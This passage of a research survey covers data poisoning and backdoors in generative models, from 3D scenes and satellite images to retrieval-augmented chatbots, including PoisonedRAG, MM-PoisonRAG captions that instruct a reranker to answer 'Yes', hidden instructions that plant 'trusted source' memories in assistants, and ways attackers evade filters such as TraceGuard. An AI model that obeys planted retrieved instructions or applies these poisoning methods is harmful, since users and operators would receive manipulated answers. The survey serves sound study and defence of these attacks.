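Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *GaussTrap*, criticise StealthAttack for treating empty space as fixed when training keeps adding blobs, and say that its illusions are unstable as the camera moves. Their own attack makes use of the added blobs. It first trains on the false picture alone, and the large errors at that viewpoint cause the software to create many tiny blobs there, which produce the illusion. Two further stages repair the neighbouring views and then the rest of the scene. The attacker does all the training himself and publishes the finished scene for others to download, as someone might publish a backdoored language model, so the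 attack doesn't have to survive a victim's training.

### Photographs that make training expensive

An attacker who can only supply photographs can try to make the reconstruction use as much memory and processing time as possible, as Lu and colleagues aimed to do. Some companies build three-dimensional models from photographs that customers upload, and a malicious customer could use up resources that others need. Such a customer supplies every photograph of the scene, so this threat model is much easier to meet than those of IPA-NeRF and StealthAttack.

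The attack works because splatting adds blobs where a picture has fine detail, and more blobs take more memory and slow training. The attacker can't directly calculate which pixel changes would add the most blobs, so he instead raises the picture's total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. This makes smooth surfaces look rough.

Roughening each photograph separately is much less effective, because the false details conflict between views and training can't fit them. The attacker therefore builds a separate splatting model of the scene, draws a view from it, roughens that view, and updates the model to match. Repeating this with other views gradually gives the model a rough surface that is consistent from every side. The attacker then uses views of this model as the poisoned photographs. This attack depends on agreement between the photographs, which StealthAttack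 had to weaken.

The table gives results for four cases. In the first three, no pixel could change by more than 16 brightness levels out of 255.

| Scene | Peak memory, clean | Peak memory, poisoned | Training time, clean | Training time, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog (synthetic) | 3,336 MB | 29,747 MB | 8.6 min | 17.4 min |
| Room | 12,316 MB | 46,238 MB | 25.4 min | 48.0 min |
| Courthouse | 11,402 MB | 12,688 MB | 13.8 min | 14.5 min |
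| Ship (synthetic), no limit on changes | 3,692 MB | 80,956 MB | 8.9 min | 44.1 min |

With the limit in place, five of the twelve scenes in the main results needed more than the 24 GB of memory on a typical high-end consumer graphics card, which would make the job crash. The effect on the courthouse scene was slight. The attack also worked, though less strongly, on a second splatting system that it wasn't designed for, raising memory use by 21% to 60% and training time by 7% to 88% under the same limit.

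Lu and colleagues tested one defence, a cap on the number of blobs. It limits the computing resources used but spoils the reconstruction, because the software can't distinguish real detail from false. A company that mainly wants to protect its other customers may find that acceptable. A memory limit on each job would probably protect them, and the attacker would get a poor model or none.

Owners of photographs may want to stop others from using them to reconstruct a scene. *Shielding the Unseen* (2023) proposes a protective perturbation that slightly warps the photographs so that a radiance field can't rebuild the scene from them.

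### Models that work on any scene

Some newer splatting models don't need separate training for each scene. They train once on many scenes and then turn a few photographs of a new place into a cloud of blobs in a single pass. These models are closer to generators in the ordinary sense, and a backdoor in one could affect everyone who downloads it. (Interactive world models, which also draw explorable places, have backdoors of their own.)

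In *GhostSplat*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) attacked three such models. The attacker fine-tunes a public model to plant a backdoor, then republishes the model, perhaps as a new version. The trigger is a faint wave pattern, which the attacker must add to the photographs a user later feeds in. The model then draws a false object at a fixed point in the scene. Other versions of the backdoor cut a hole in the scene or recolour part of it.

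The object appeared in 96% of 200 new scenes for the pixelSplat model when both input photographs contained the trigger, and never without the trigger. For the other two models, it appeared in 75% of 40 scenes and 79% of 38. Software judged success by the colour contrast where the object should be. The hole also changed the calculated distances, which could affect a robot that uses them to plan its path, but Gao and colleagues didn't test a robot or a planner.

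The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. At poison rates of 5% and 10% it failed completely, at 25% it succeeded in 75% of cases, and at 50% it succeeded in 90%. All these runs had the same number of training steps, so a lower rate might be enough with longer training. An attacker who fine-tunes the model himself can choose any rate, but someone contributing to another person's dataset would struggle to supply a quarter of it.

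Agreement between views mattered here too. An object anchored at one point in space was easy to plant, while attempts to plant an object that appeared in one view and not the other always failed. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the two views differed by only about 0.2 degrees as seen from the object, so the model had to make the object vanish after an almost imperceptible movement. The consistent object withstood one obvious defence, which is to average out anything that differs between neighbouring views. This removed a false object that appeared in a single view, but left the backdoor's success rate at 98%.

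This backdoor is hard to use because the attacker must also add the trigger to the user's photographs, which requires access to the camera's software or to the files as they are processed or transmitted. When only one of the two photographs had the trigger, the object appeared in 56% or 5% of views, depending on which photograph it was. Further training on clean data also removed the backdoor from pixelSplat with no measured loss of quality, though gentler training left it working 60% to 80% of the time.

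An attacker can disrupt reusable models without a backdoor or any other tampering with training by altering the input photographs. Meng, Manicke and colleagues (2025) do this to reusable radiance fields in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness in GNeRFs*. The alterations have to be worked out for each set of photographs, whereas GhostSplat uses the same pattern for every scene.

### Maps, satellite images and movement traces

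Research on poisoned satellite and aerial images includes attacks on classifiers. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) illustrates a backdoor attack with UC Merced, a collection of aerial images labelled by land use. The attack uses the BadNets method, which adds a trigger to some of the images and labels them falsely.

*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) makes the trigger harder to see by filtering out its fine detail before blending it into an image. The attack does this with a wavelet transform, which separates an image's broad shapes from its fine detail.

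The survey also describes a backdoor in a group of drones that share computing work. The backdoor could exhaust the drones' limited resources and cut an observation mission short, an aim similar to Poison-splat's.

The land-use attack succeeds when a model chooses the wrong label. An attack on a generator of satellite images would have to make it draw something false, such as a bridge that doesn't exist, so the classifier results don't apply to generators. The same was true of the results for speech recognisers. A fabricated satellite image, like any other forgery, counts as a data manipulation attack only if someone plants it where a model will train on it or look it up.

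Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so earlier and later images can contradict a fabricated one, much as other photographs of a scene contradict a false object in it. This helps only if the developer compares the images, because training on each image separately may never bring the conflicting ones together.

False edits to a volunteer-maintained map resemble the Wikipedia edits that Carlini and colleagues studied, because a developer might copy the map before anyone removes a false road. The map may also have only one record of a given road, leaving no other record to check the edit against.

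Movement traces are closer to tables, and as with tables, an organisation might share artificial journeys instead of real ones. An attacker who contributed false journeys could make a street look busier than it is, or make two places seem connected when few people travel between them. Simple checks would catch a car that crosses a city in ten seconds, but not a plausible journey that never took place.

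## What happens when a model looks up manipulated material?

A model's training data ends at some date and usually leaves out an organisation's private files, so many chatbots look up documents or pictures before they answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Retrieval poisoning targets the collection these systems search.

A typical system works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every item in the collection.
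2. The software scores each item by how closely its vector matches the question's, for example by the cosine of the angle between them, and fetches the *k* items with the highest scores.
3. The language model receives the question together with those *k* items and bases its answer on them.

A manipulated item succeeds only if the system fetches it and the model then answers as if it were true.

### False texts

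In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) turned these two requirements into a method for attacking text systems. The attacker picks a question, such as who runs OpenAI, and a false answer, such as Tim Cook. The two requirements can conflict, because a text that merely repeated the question would score very highly but wouldn't contain the false answer. The attacker therefore first writes a passage that would make a model give the false answer if it read nothing else, then adds an opening that makes the whole text resemble the question without weakening the passage.

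In one test, Zou and colleagues added five manipulated texts per question to a database of 2.68 million genuine ones. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions, although the attacker could neither read the database nor query the models. Five earlier attacks each succeeded on fewer than 70% of them.

Five texts are about 0.0002% of that database, but only the *k* texts retrieved from it enter the context. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts retrieved outnumber those with the correct answer. The paper proposes a rival attack, so stressing this weakness helps its case, but the criticism is plausible. False descriptions also made up most of the retrieved items in the attack on music systems.

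### False pictures with captions

*MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) attacks systems that answer written questions from a collection of captioned pictures. The retriever ignores the captions and compares the question with the pictures using CLIP, a model that gives a picture and a matching text similar vectors. In most of the tests, a second model, the reranker, then judges whether each retrieved picture is relevant, with or without its caption. The best-ranked items go to a third model, the generator, which writes the answer.

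The false picture therefore has to win the search, while the caption can help it past the reranker and supply the false answer.

In the attack that targets a single question, GPT-4 writes a false but plausible caption and Stable Diffusion generates a picture to match. For example, if a singer wore a black dress to a gala and the question is what colour it was, the caption describes her in a long white dress. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can also change the picture's pixels slightly, in many small steps, to bring its vector closer to the question's.

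The attack on all questions starts from random noise instead of a relevant picture. CLIP's vectors for pictures form one cluster and its vectors for questions form another. The attacker adjusts the noise until its vector moves towards the cluster of questions, where it can match almost any question better than a genuine picture does. The caption claims that the picture is always relevant and tells the reranker to answer "Yes". In the strongest version, the attacker adjusts the picture to maximise a weighted sum of three quantities:

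An attacker can manipulate material to influence the retriever, the reranker and the generator together, by maximizing a weighted sum:

*λ*₁ · similarity to the questions + *λ*₂ · reranker's tendency to say "Yes" + (1 − *λ*₁ − *λ*₂) · generator's tendency to say "sorry"

The versions assume very different access:

| Version | Models whose parameters the attacker has | Items added |
|---|---|---|
| One question, basic | None | 1 per question |
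| One question, optimised | Retriever | 1 per question |
| All questions, five items | Retriever | 5 in total |
| All questions, single item | Retriever, reranker and generator | 1 in total |

In every version, the attacker knows the questions beforehand and can add items but can't change existing ones. In the attack on all questions, "all" means every question in the test. The method adjusts the picture using those same questions, so the main results don't show how well the picture would work on new ones.

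#### One question

Ha and colleagues used 125 questions from the MultimodalQA test and 1,261 from the WebQA test. They kept only questions that two models, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, both got wrong without looking anything up. This makes sense for testing retrieval, but it left the models with little knowledge of their own to check a false item against. The table shows how often the system gave the attacker's answer on MultimodalQA.

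| Attacker's access, and model used | No reranker | Reranker sees picture | Reranker sees picture and caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, LLaVA | 22.4% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| None, Qwen-VL-Chat | 26.4% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Retriever, LLaVA | 56.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| Retriever, Qwen-VL-Chat | 55.2% | 38.4% | 49.6% |

The highest rate, 56.8%, requires access to the retriever. Without any access, the highest rate is 46.4%, which is still high for one false item.

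The reranker, which is meant to improve the choice of items, made the basic attack more successful. This is probably because a system with a reranker first fetched five items instead of one, which gave the false item more chances to get in, and because that item's caption had been written to fit the question. But the reranker reduced the success of the optimised attack, whose pixel changes targeted only the retriever.

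On WebQA, the system fetched the false item up to 99.8% of the time but gave the attacker's answer at most 23.0% of the time. Ha and colleagues point out that the generator receives two items on WebQA, so a genuine one can counteract the false one. That can explain only part of the result, because in the run with the 99.8% rate, a correct item was present for only about a fifth of the questions. The system also answered only 26.0% of questions correctly before the attack.

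#### All questions

A single injected item cut Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy on WebQA from 22.7% to 0%. This version of the attack required full access to all three models. In its other WebQA tests, accuracy fell to 0.6% or less. On MultimodalQA, accuracy fell from 46–59% to 1.6–23.2%, depending on the set-up.

On WebQA, the system still fetched roughly half of the genuine items, yet it almost never answered correctly. The picture contained no false information, so its pixels apparently caused the failures by pushing the generator directly towards replying "sorry".

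An attacker with access only to the retriever used five false items to reduce accuracy to 8.8% on MultimodalQA and to between 12.7% and 15.0% on WebQA. Genuine items almost disappeared from the results, probably because the five false ones could fill all five places on the reranker's list.

#### Other retrievers and defences

An attacker who doesn't know which retriever a system uses can optimise pictures against a public one. When the attack targeted a single question, pictures optimised for CLIP also worked against two other retrievers, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. The attack on all questions transferred less well.

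Ha and colleagues tested two filters that examine pictures and captions together, each set to wrongly flag 5% of genuine items. The first, which checks that each caption fits its picture, caught no false items. This is unsurprising for the attack on one question, because the attacker makes the picture match the caption. The second, which detects odd text and altered pixels, caught 10.4% of the basic attack's items but at most 4.0% of those aimed at all questions, below the 5% it would flag in clean data. The captions in the attack on all questions contain an obvious command, so a filter that looks for such commands might do better. Zou and colleagues cite detectors that find them reliably.

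### The Pravda network

Many deployed chatbots search the open web, and outsiders usually can't see everything the chatbots fetch. The best-known dispute about manipulated web material concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites with no connection to the newspaper. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios reported in *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine.

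In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure than NewsGuard. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site and only four did both. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

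Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, rather than to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for both kinds.

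That argument isn't decisive, because manipulation of search results should work first on narrow questions. For a broad question, a Pravda page has to outrank reports from many established news organisations, but for a narrow one it may be the only close match. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda republishes material whether or not other media have covered it, and doesn't seem to aim at data voids. Republishing this way will still fill some voids, though. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a separate investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, describes the suspected tactic as targeting data voids, which combines the two explanations.

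The study suggests that people who ask ordinary questions rarely encounter these sites. However, it is small, and its averages hide large differences between chatbots. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, in 27% of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none.

### Training or live search?

News reports often describe the Pravda case as poisoned training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) does so in its title, but the article quotes NewsGuard as referring to the chatbots' "retrieved data". The difference affects the remedy, because an operator can remove a site from search results in a day, but removing what a model learned from the site may require more training.

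A false answer alone doesn't show that a chatbot looked up manipulated material. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never cited Pravda. It might have learned the claims in training, read them on a page it didn't list, or guessed wrong. Citations don't prove where an answer came from either, because chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers. Alyukov and colleagues tested the four chatbots through their public websites and didn't compare answers with and without search.

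A better test would need control over the search:

- Ask one fixed version of the model the same questions many times with search switched off. Any false claim it still supports can't come from live search.
- Switch search on and record every page the system fetches, including pages it doesn't cite. Then repeat the run with only the Pravda pages removed. If the false claims disappear, those pages were responsible.
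- Include invented claims that no website has published. The share that the model accepts shows how often it agrees with a false suggestion without having read it anywhere.

A claim that persists without search could still be a guess or come from another source in the training data. To show that Pravda's pages caused it, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with those pages and one without, as Graf and colleagues did with small models and planted comments. No published audit of the network seems to have checked whether claims persist without search or compared two such copies.

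### Pages written to win recommendations

When a chatbot repeats a false claim within a day of its publication, live search is the likely cause, because developers don't normally train and release a new model that quickly. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Futurism, Anthropic's Claude didn't present the claim as true. The other chatbots' answers sometimes included a note that the page might be a joke, until Germain added a line saying it wasn't satire.

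Nobody else had written about the subject, so it was a data void. A Business Insider reporter later published a page that ranked herself first, but the chatbot still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false. One failed attempt proves little, but it fits the laboratory results, in which a false item does best when few others compete with it.

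Companies use the same method to sell things. Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* describes AI answers that falsely called a brand of cannabis gummies free of side effects. Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came straight from press releases by the companies they recommended. Germain also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a company's own page that ranked the company first. He doesn't name the study, so the figure is hard to check.

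Some companies hide instructions that tell an AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, according to The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026). Unlike ordinary looked-up material, an instruction saved in the assistant's memory can affect later conversations, even if the user never returns to the page that contained it.

On 15 May 2026, Google updated its spam policies to state that they cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the change applies existing rules rather than creating new ones. A fake contest clearly breaks these policies. A shoe company that openly ranks its own boots first is a harder case, because its page may contain nothing false, and the manipulation succeeds only if the chatbot presents the company's opinion as independent.

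## How is success measured, and can results be compared?

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as manipulation, and they count very different things. Shan and colleagues counted pictures that a classifier assigned to the wrong concept, while Souly and colleagues required a rise in perplexity. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared backdoors in image generators by using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read pictures, to check whether the attacker's content had appeared.

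| Data and study | What the attacker controls | Poison | What counts as success | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Souly and colleagues | Some pretraining documents | 250 documents, at most 0.0035% of tokens | Trigger raises perplexity by more than 50 | 300 prompts per model | Rise above 200 at every model size |
| Images, BadT2I attack in Lin and colleagues | The training run | 500 items | GPT-4o finds a cat in place of a dog | About 1,000 pictures | 40.3% |
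| Video, Wang and colleagues (LaVie, split content) | Fine-tuning data | 200 of 1,000 clips | A judge model, or viewers, find the hidden content | 1,000 videos for the model, 100 for viewers | 84.3% (model), 92.3% (viewers) |
| Interactive video, Wu and colleagues | The fine-tuning run | 37.5% of 100 clips | Neighbouring frames differ by 0.27 or less, or viewers see a frozen picture | 100 clips | 91.0% (software), 89.6% (viewers) |
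| Music, Wen and colleagues | A searchable database | 5 descriptions per request | Closer match to the attacker's theme | 50 requests | Similarity rises from 0.25 to 0.45 |
| Tables, Alparslan (TabPFN-3.5) | Rows in the context | 1 row among 432 to 2,400 | A correct prediction becomes wrong | 1,316 rows | 65% |
| Scenes, Ke and colleagues | Starting points and training | 1 edited photograph, placed blobs and noise | False object scores above 25 decibels, other views lose at most 3 | 7 scenes | 7 of 7 |
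| Retrieval, Ha and colleagues | Items in the collection | 1 item per question | The system gives the attacker's answer | 125 questions | 46.4% |

The figure of 1,000 pictures is inferred from BackdoorDM's success rates, which are all multiples of 0.1 percentage points. The table has no row for maps or movement traces because most published attacks on geographic data target classifiers.

The last column shows more successful attacks on interactive video than on tables, but the video attacker also had more control over training. Wu and colleagues' attacker supplied more than a third of the training clips and changed the training objective, while Alparslan's replaced a single row. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that measure different things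 or measure them badly. Their main example is jailbreaking, but the argument applies equally well to poisoning.

Studies also differ in which cases they count. Alparslan left out predictions that were wrong before the attack, whereas Ha and colleagues kept only questions that two models got wrong without looking anything up. Allowing more attempts also raises the success rate. In the study of poisoned models that operate a computer, a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)³². An 8% chance per attempt therefore gives 93%, about the same as the 92.7% reported for the largest model.

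### When the judge is wrong

A judge model can miss real successes and count false ones. Let *p* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Then:

measured rate = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*)

False successes distort the measured success rate most when an attack rarely works. With *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 (invented figures), an attack that never works would have a measured success rate of 10%, and one that works 5% of the time would have a measured rate of 14%.

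Running the judge on an unpoisoned model gives an estimate of *f*, because any success it reports there is false. In Wang and colleagues' video tests, both the judge model and the volunteers found a 0% success rate on the unpoisoned model. The judge's 84.3% for the LaVie result in the table should therefore equal *s* · *p*. If the volunteers' 92.3% was correct, the judge detected about 91% of the successes. For the same attack on Open-Sora, the judge's rate was 80.5% and the volunteers' was 79.5%. These figures would put *s* slightly above 100%, which is impossible, so either the volunteers missed some successes or their 100 videos weren't quite typical. Comparing the judge's and people's verdicts on each video in a shared set would show which.

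### Where the cut-off comes from

A success rate based on a numerical score depends on the cut-off, unless the scores are far from it. Souly and colleagues used a cut-off of 50, but this choice hardly affects their 250-document result because every model ended with a score above 200. The success rate of Ke and colleagues' attack on scenes varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on how strict the thresholds were.

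Wu and colleagues set their cut-off at the lowest score among 100 ordinary videos. If new ordinary videos resemble those 100, each has an average chance of 1/(*n* + 1) of scoring below the lowest of *n* earlier ones, which is about 1% for 100 videos and 5% for 20. An unlucky sample can make the chance higher, with a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3% for 100 videos and 14% for 20. So 100 videos are enough to keep false alarms rare, but the cut-off still depends entirely on the stillest video. If that video had scored 0.15 instead of 0.27, some of the videos counted as "frozen" might not have been.

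The 0.27 cut-off seems to have been a little lenient. Wu and colleagues tested eleven kinds of trigger, including older ones, and for ten of them the success rate measured by software was higher than the rate judged by viewers. The gap was usually a few percentage points, but reached eight for one of the older image triggers. It would help to report results at several cut-offs, and to count how many of the backdoored model's own untriggered videos fall below each one. Videos from a clean model may not be a good guide, because the backdoor also changed the model's ordinary output.

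### What 100 cases can show

Even a perfect judge leaves uncertainty when the test is small. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. One good method for yes-or-no results is the Wilson interval. For a measured rate *p* on *n* cases, with *z* = 1.96 for 95% intervals, it is:

centre = (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

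half-width = *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 91 successes in 100 cases:

- centre = (0.91 + 0.0192) / 1.0384 = 0.895
- half-width = 1.96 × 0.0302 / 1.0384 = 0.057

The interval therefore runs from about 84% to 95%. With 910 successes in 1,000 cases, it would run from 89% to 93%.

This affects how to read Wu and colleagues' comparisons. Adding a text trigger to the movements lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 84.7%, but on 100 clips a gap of that size could easily be chance. The lead over the best older method, at 69.4%, is too large for that. (Several of these rates aren't whole percentages, so they probably average more than one run over the same clips. Repeated runs don't add new clips, so they narrow the interval less than the same number of new clips would.)

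Success rates from smaller tests are even less certain. Ke and colleagues' attack on scenes succeeded 6 times out of 7 without added noise and 7 times out of 7 with it. The intervals are 49% to 97% and 65% to 100%, so these counts can't show that the noise helped. Rathbun and colleagues' attack made a gun appear in all 20 generated robot videos, which gives an interval of 84% to 100%.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give that last result an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, even though 20 videos cannot rule out a lower true rate. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. Another common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, with 15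 yes-or-no cases, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true rate only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson intervals. With 100 cases, the figures were 91% and 95%.

All these formulas assume independent cases, and they account only for the uncertainty from which cases happened to be in the test. Alparslan's 1,316 rows come from 30 datasets, and rows from the same dataset tend to behave alike, so he averaged within each dataset and ran his statistical tests on the 30 averages. Training the same model again can also give a different result, so Souly and colleagues trained each version three times. Many later studies couldn't afford to do this or didn't attempt it.

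### Benchmarks with common conditions

A benchmark removes some of these differences by running many attacks under the same conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) built an early one in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, when most of this research concerned image classifiers. Industry practitioners had named poisoning as their greatest worry among attacks on machine learning, but nobody could say which poisoning attacks were most effective, because researchers had tested them in different ways, even when the attacks had the same aim. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that results were highly sensitive to the test set-up and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings.

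*BackdoorDM* does the same for diffusion models, with nine attacks and four defences. It groups attacks by how the attacker defines the false output. In generators without prompts, the attacker makes marked noise produce a chosen picture. In generators with prompts, the attacker either supplies his own images or makes the model draw what an altered prompt would produce, with something added, removed or replaced.

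The benchmark also distinguishes five targets:

- a fixed picture
- a patch added to the picture
- an extra object
- a replaced object
- a changed style

GPT-4o scores the results by answering questions about each picture. For the prompt "three black dogs", it would check for a dog, for three dogs and for black dogs. The share of "yes" answers measures how much of the prompt the picture matches. GPT-4o also answers a separate question about whether the attacker's target is present, so an attack that produces the target but loses the rest of the prompt scores high on the target measure and low on the prompt measure.

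The next table shows results for replacing a dog with a cat. ViT is an ordinary image classifier. PaaS has two versions, both of which use techniques for teaching a generator something new from a few pictures.

| Attack | Poisoned items | Cat found by GPT-4o | Cat found by ViT | Rest of prompt kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 25,600 | 96.8% | 95.4% | 5.5% |
| PaaS, textual inversion | 6 | 88.7% | 76.3% | 30.3% |
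| EvilEdit | 0 | 61.1% | 37.1% | 85.3% |
| PaaS, DreamBooth | 6 | 51.3% | 43.3% | 60.2% |
| BadT2I | 500 | 40.3% | 24.8% | 82.2% |

No attack does best on every measure. Rickrolling nearly always produces the cat but loses almost everything else the user asked for, which is expected because it replaces the user's prompt with the attacker's. EvilEdit keeps most of the prompt and needs no poisoned data, because it edits the model directly in about 17 seconds. Its results therefore don't show what an attacker who can only supply images could do.

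The choice of judge changes the ranking. EvilEdit ranks third with GPT-4o as the judge and fourth with ViT. Lin and colleagues prefer GPT-4o, partly because ViT has a fixed list of narrow labels that often don't match the attacker's target. That is a reasonable objection, but GPT-4o's higher scores don't show that it is more accurate. Human judgments of the same images could check this, but the main results include none.

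Success rates vary widely with an attack's target, the change it is meant to cause in the output. With 500 poisoned items, BadT2I succeeded 40.3% of the time at replacing an object, 91.3% at changing the style and 99.6% at adding a patch. Lin and colleagues suggest that targets are easier to achieve when they don't conflict with the prompt, and warn that most of their scores can be compared only within one type of target.

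An attack can also do much worse on a shared benchmark than in its original tests. The original tests of BiBadDiff, which poisons a small part of the training data in the style of BadNets, used a small classification dataset and prompts like "a photo of a" plus a class name. With the benchmark's longer descriptions, the attack succeeded only 34.1% of the time and badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures. Lin and colleagues think the simpler prompts in the original tests may explain the difference.

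For text, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) provides a standard procedure for running and assessing backdoor attacks on several language models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the benchmark covers four strategies: poisoned data, altered parameters, steering of the model's internal state, and attacks on the model's written reasoning. Only the first is clearly data poisoning, so the results for the other three don't show what an attacker could achieve through data alone. *BackdoorLLM* also found signs that larger models may be more vulnerable to some backdoors. PoisonBench covers poisoned preference feedback.

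There seems to be no comparable benchmark for poisoned generators of video, speech, music, tables or three-dimensional scenes. Lin and colleagues plan to add speech and video to theirs. The BackdoorMBTI benchmark includes audio, but for classification rather than generation. *TabAttackBench* covers tables but tests changes to the query row rather than poisoned data.

### Controls, clean performance and defences

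To show that poisoning caused an attack's success, testers need to run an unpoisoned model with the trigger, as well as the poisoned model with and without it. The trigger phrase or pattern might have had the same effect without poisoning. Alparslan's correctly labelled copies served a similar purpose. Testers also need an unpoisoned model to judge clean performance.

Tests of defences need these comparisons too. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious pairs of pictures and text before training. The filter relies on the idea that poisoned pairs have to push the model in a common direction, which tends to leave a pattern in the collection even when each pair looks plausible. For example, the same phrase may appear with pictures that have little else in common.

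TraceGuard measures six such patterns, combines them into five rankings and counts how many rankings put each pair in the top tenth. It then looks for a group of pairs with unusually high counts. If the group makes up a share *q* of the collection, and its average count exceeds everyone else's by *c*, the filter chooses the group with the highest value of:

*q* · (*c* − 2)

A group of 5% with *c* = 3.5 scores 0.075, higher than the 0.05 for a group of 10% with *c* = 2.5. A further step adjusts the group, for instance by adding other pairs that contain the same unusual phrase.

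Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. Of the competing filters, the one that caught the most poisoned pairs removed 46.9% of them and 23.0% of the clean ones. Li and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data to check whether filtering stopped the attacks. In 13 of the 19 set-ups, the attack then worked at most 1% of the time.

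The exceptions show why a detection rate isn't enough. The filter removed 91% of the poison in the ToxicTextCLIP attack, yet the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing only the poison the filter had found left the success rate at 79%, while removing all the poison cut it to 1.6%. One of the 13 apparent successes, against CorruptEncoder, isn't evidence that the filter works, because that attack had succeeded only 0.02% of the time without any defence.

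Training on less data might also weaken an attack. To check this, Li and colleagues removed as many pairs as the TraceGuard filter did, but chose them at random or by other criteria. The BadCLIP++ attack still worked more than 87% of the time, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard, so it mattered which pairs the filter removed.

The filter also has drawbacks that its average scores don't show. Defending against the MP-Nav attack reduced performance on the ordinary task by 14 points. On collections with no poison, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs, and 20% when the data came from mixed sources. This is partly because it removes the smallest share it has tested even when no group stands out.

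Attackers who know about a defence can try to evade it. Varying the wording of one text-triggered attack left TraceGuard detecting only 13% of the poison and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%. Evasion can also weaken the attack. Changing both pictures and text hid nearly all the BadCLIP++ poison, but the attack then worked only 8% of the time even without a filter. TraceGuard's failure at low poison rates is a more serious limit. It missed the poison at all four rates below 5% that Li and colleagues tested, and an outsider who plants data on the web would normally poison far less than 5% of the dataset.

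A defence tested on one kind of data may do much worse on another. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) detects triggered inputs by changing each input slightly and checking whether the generator keeps producing much the same picture, which suggests a backdoor. In the paper's own tests, its average AUC was nearly 100% for generators without prompts and 90% for those with them. In Wu and colleagues' tests on interactive video, it caught only 18% of inputs with a movement trigger while flagging 5% of ordinary ones. The movement trigger explains only part of the low detection rate, because UFID also caught just 54% of inputs with the simple BadNets trigger on the same video model.

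### Comparisons across kinds of data

Fendley and colleagues propose a common set of measures, including success rate, clean performance, efficiency and persistence, which they believe could apply to any kind of data with minor changes. Using a common set would make it easier to see what a study left out. But success rates would still count different events, such as a video freezing or a model giving the wrong label, so a 90% rate for one would not be equivalent to a 90% rate for the other.

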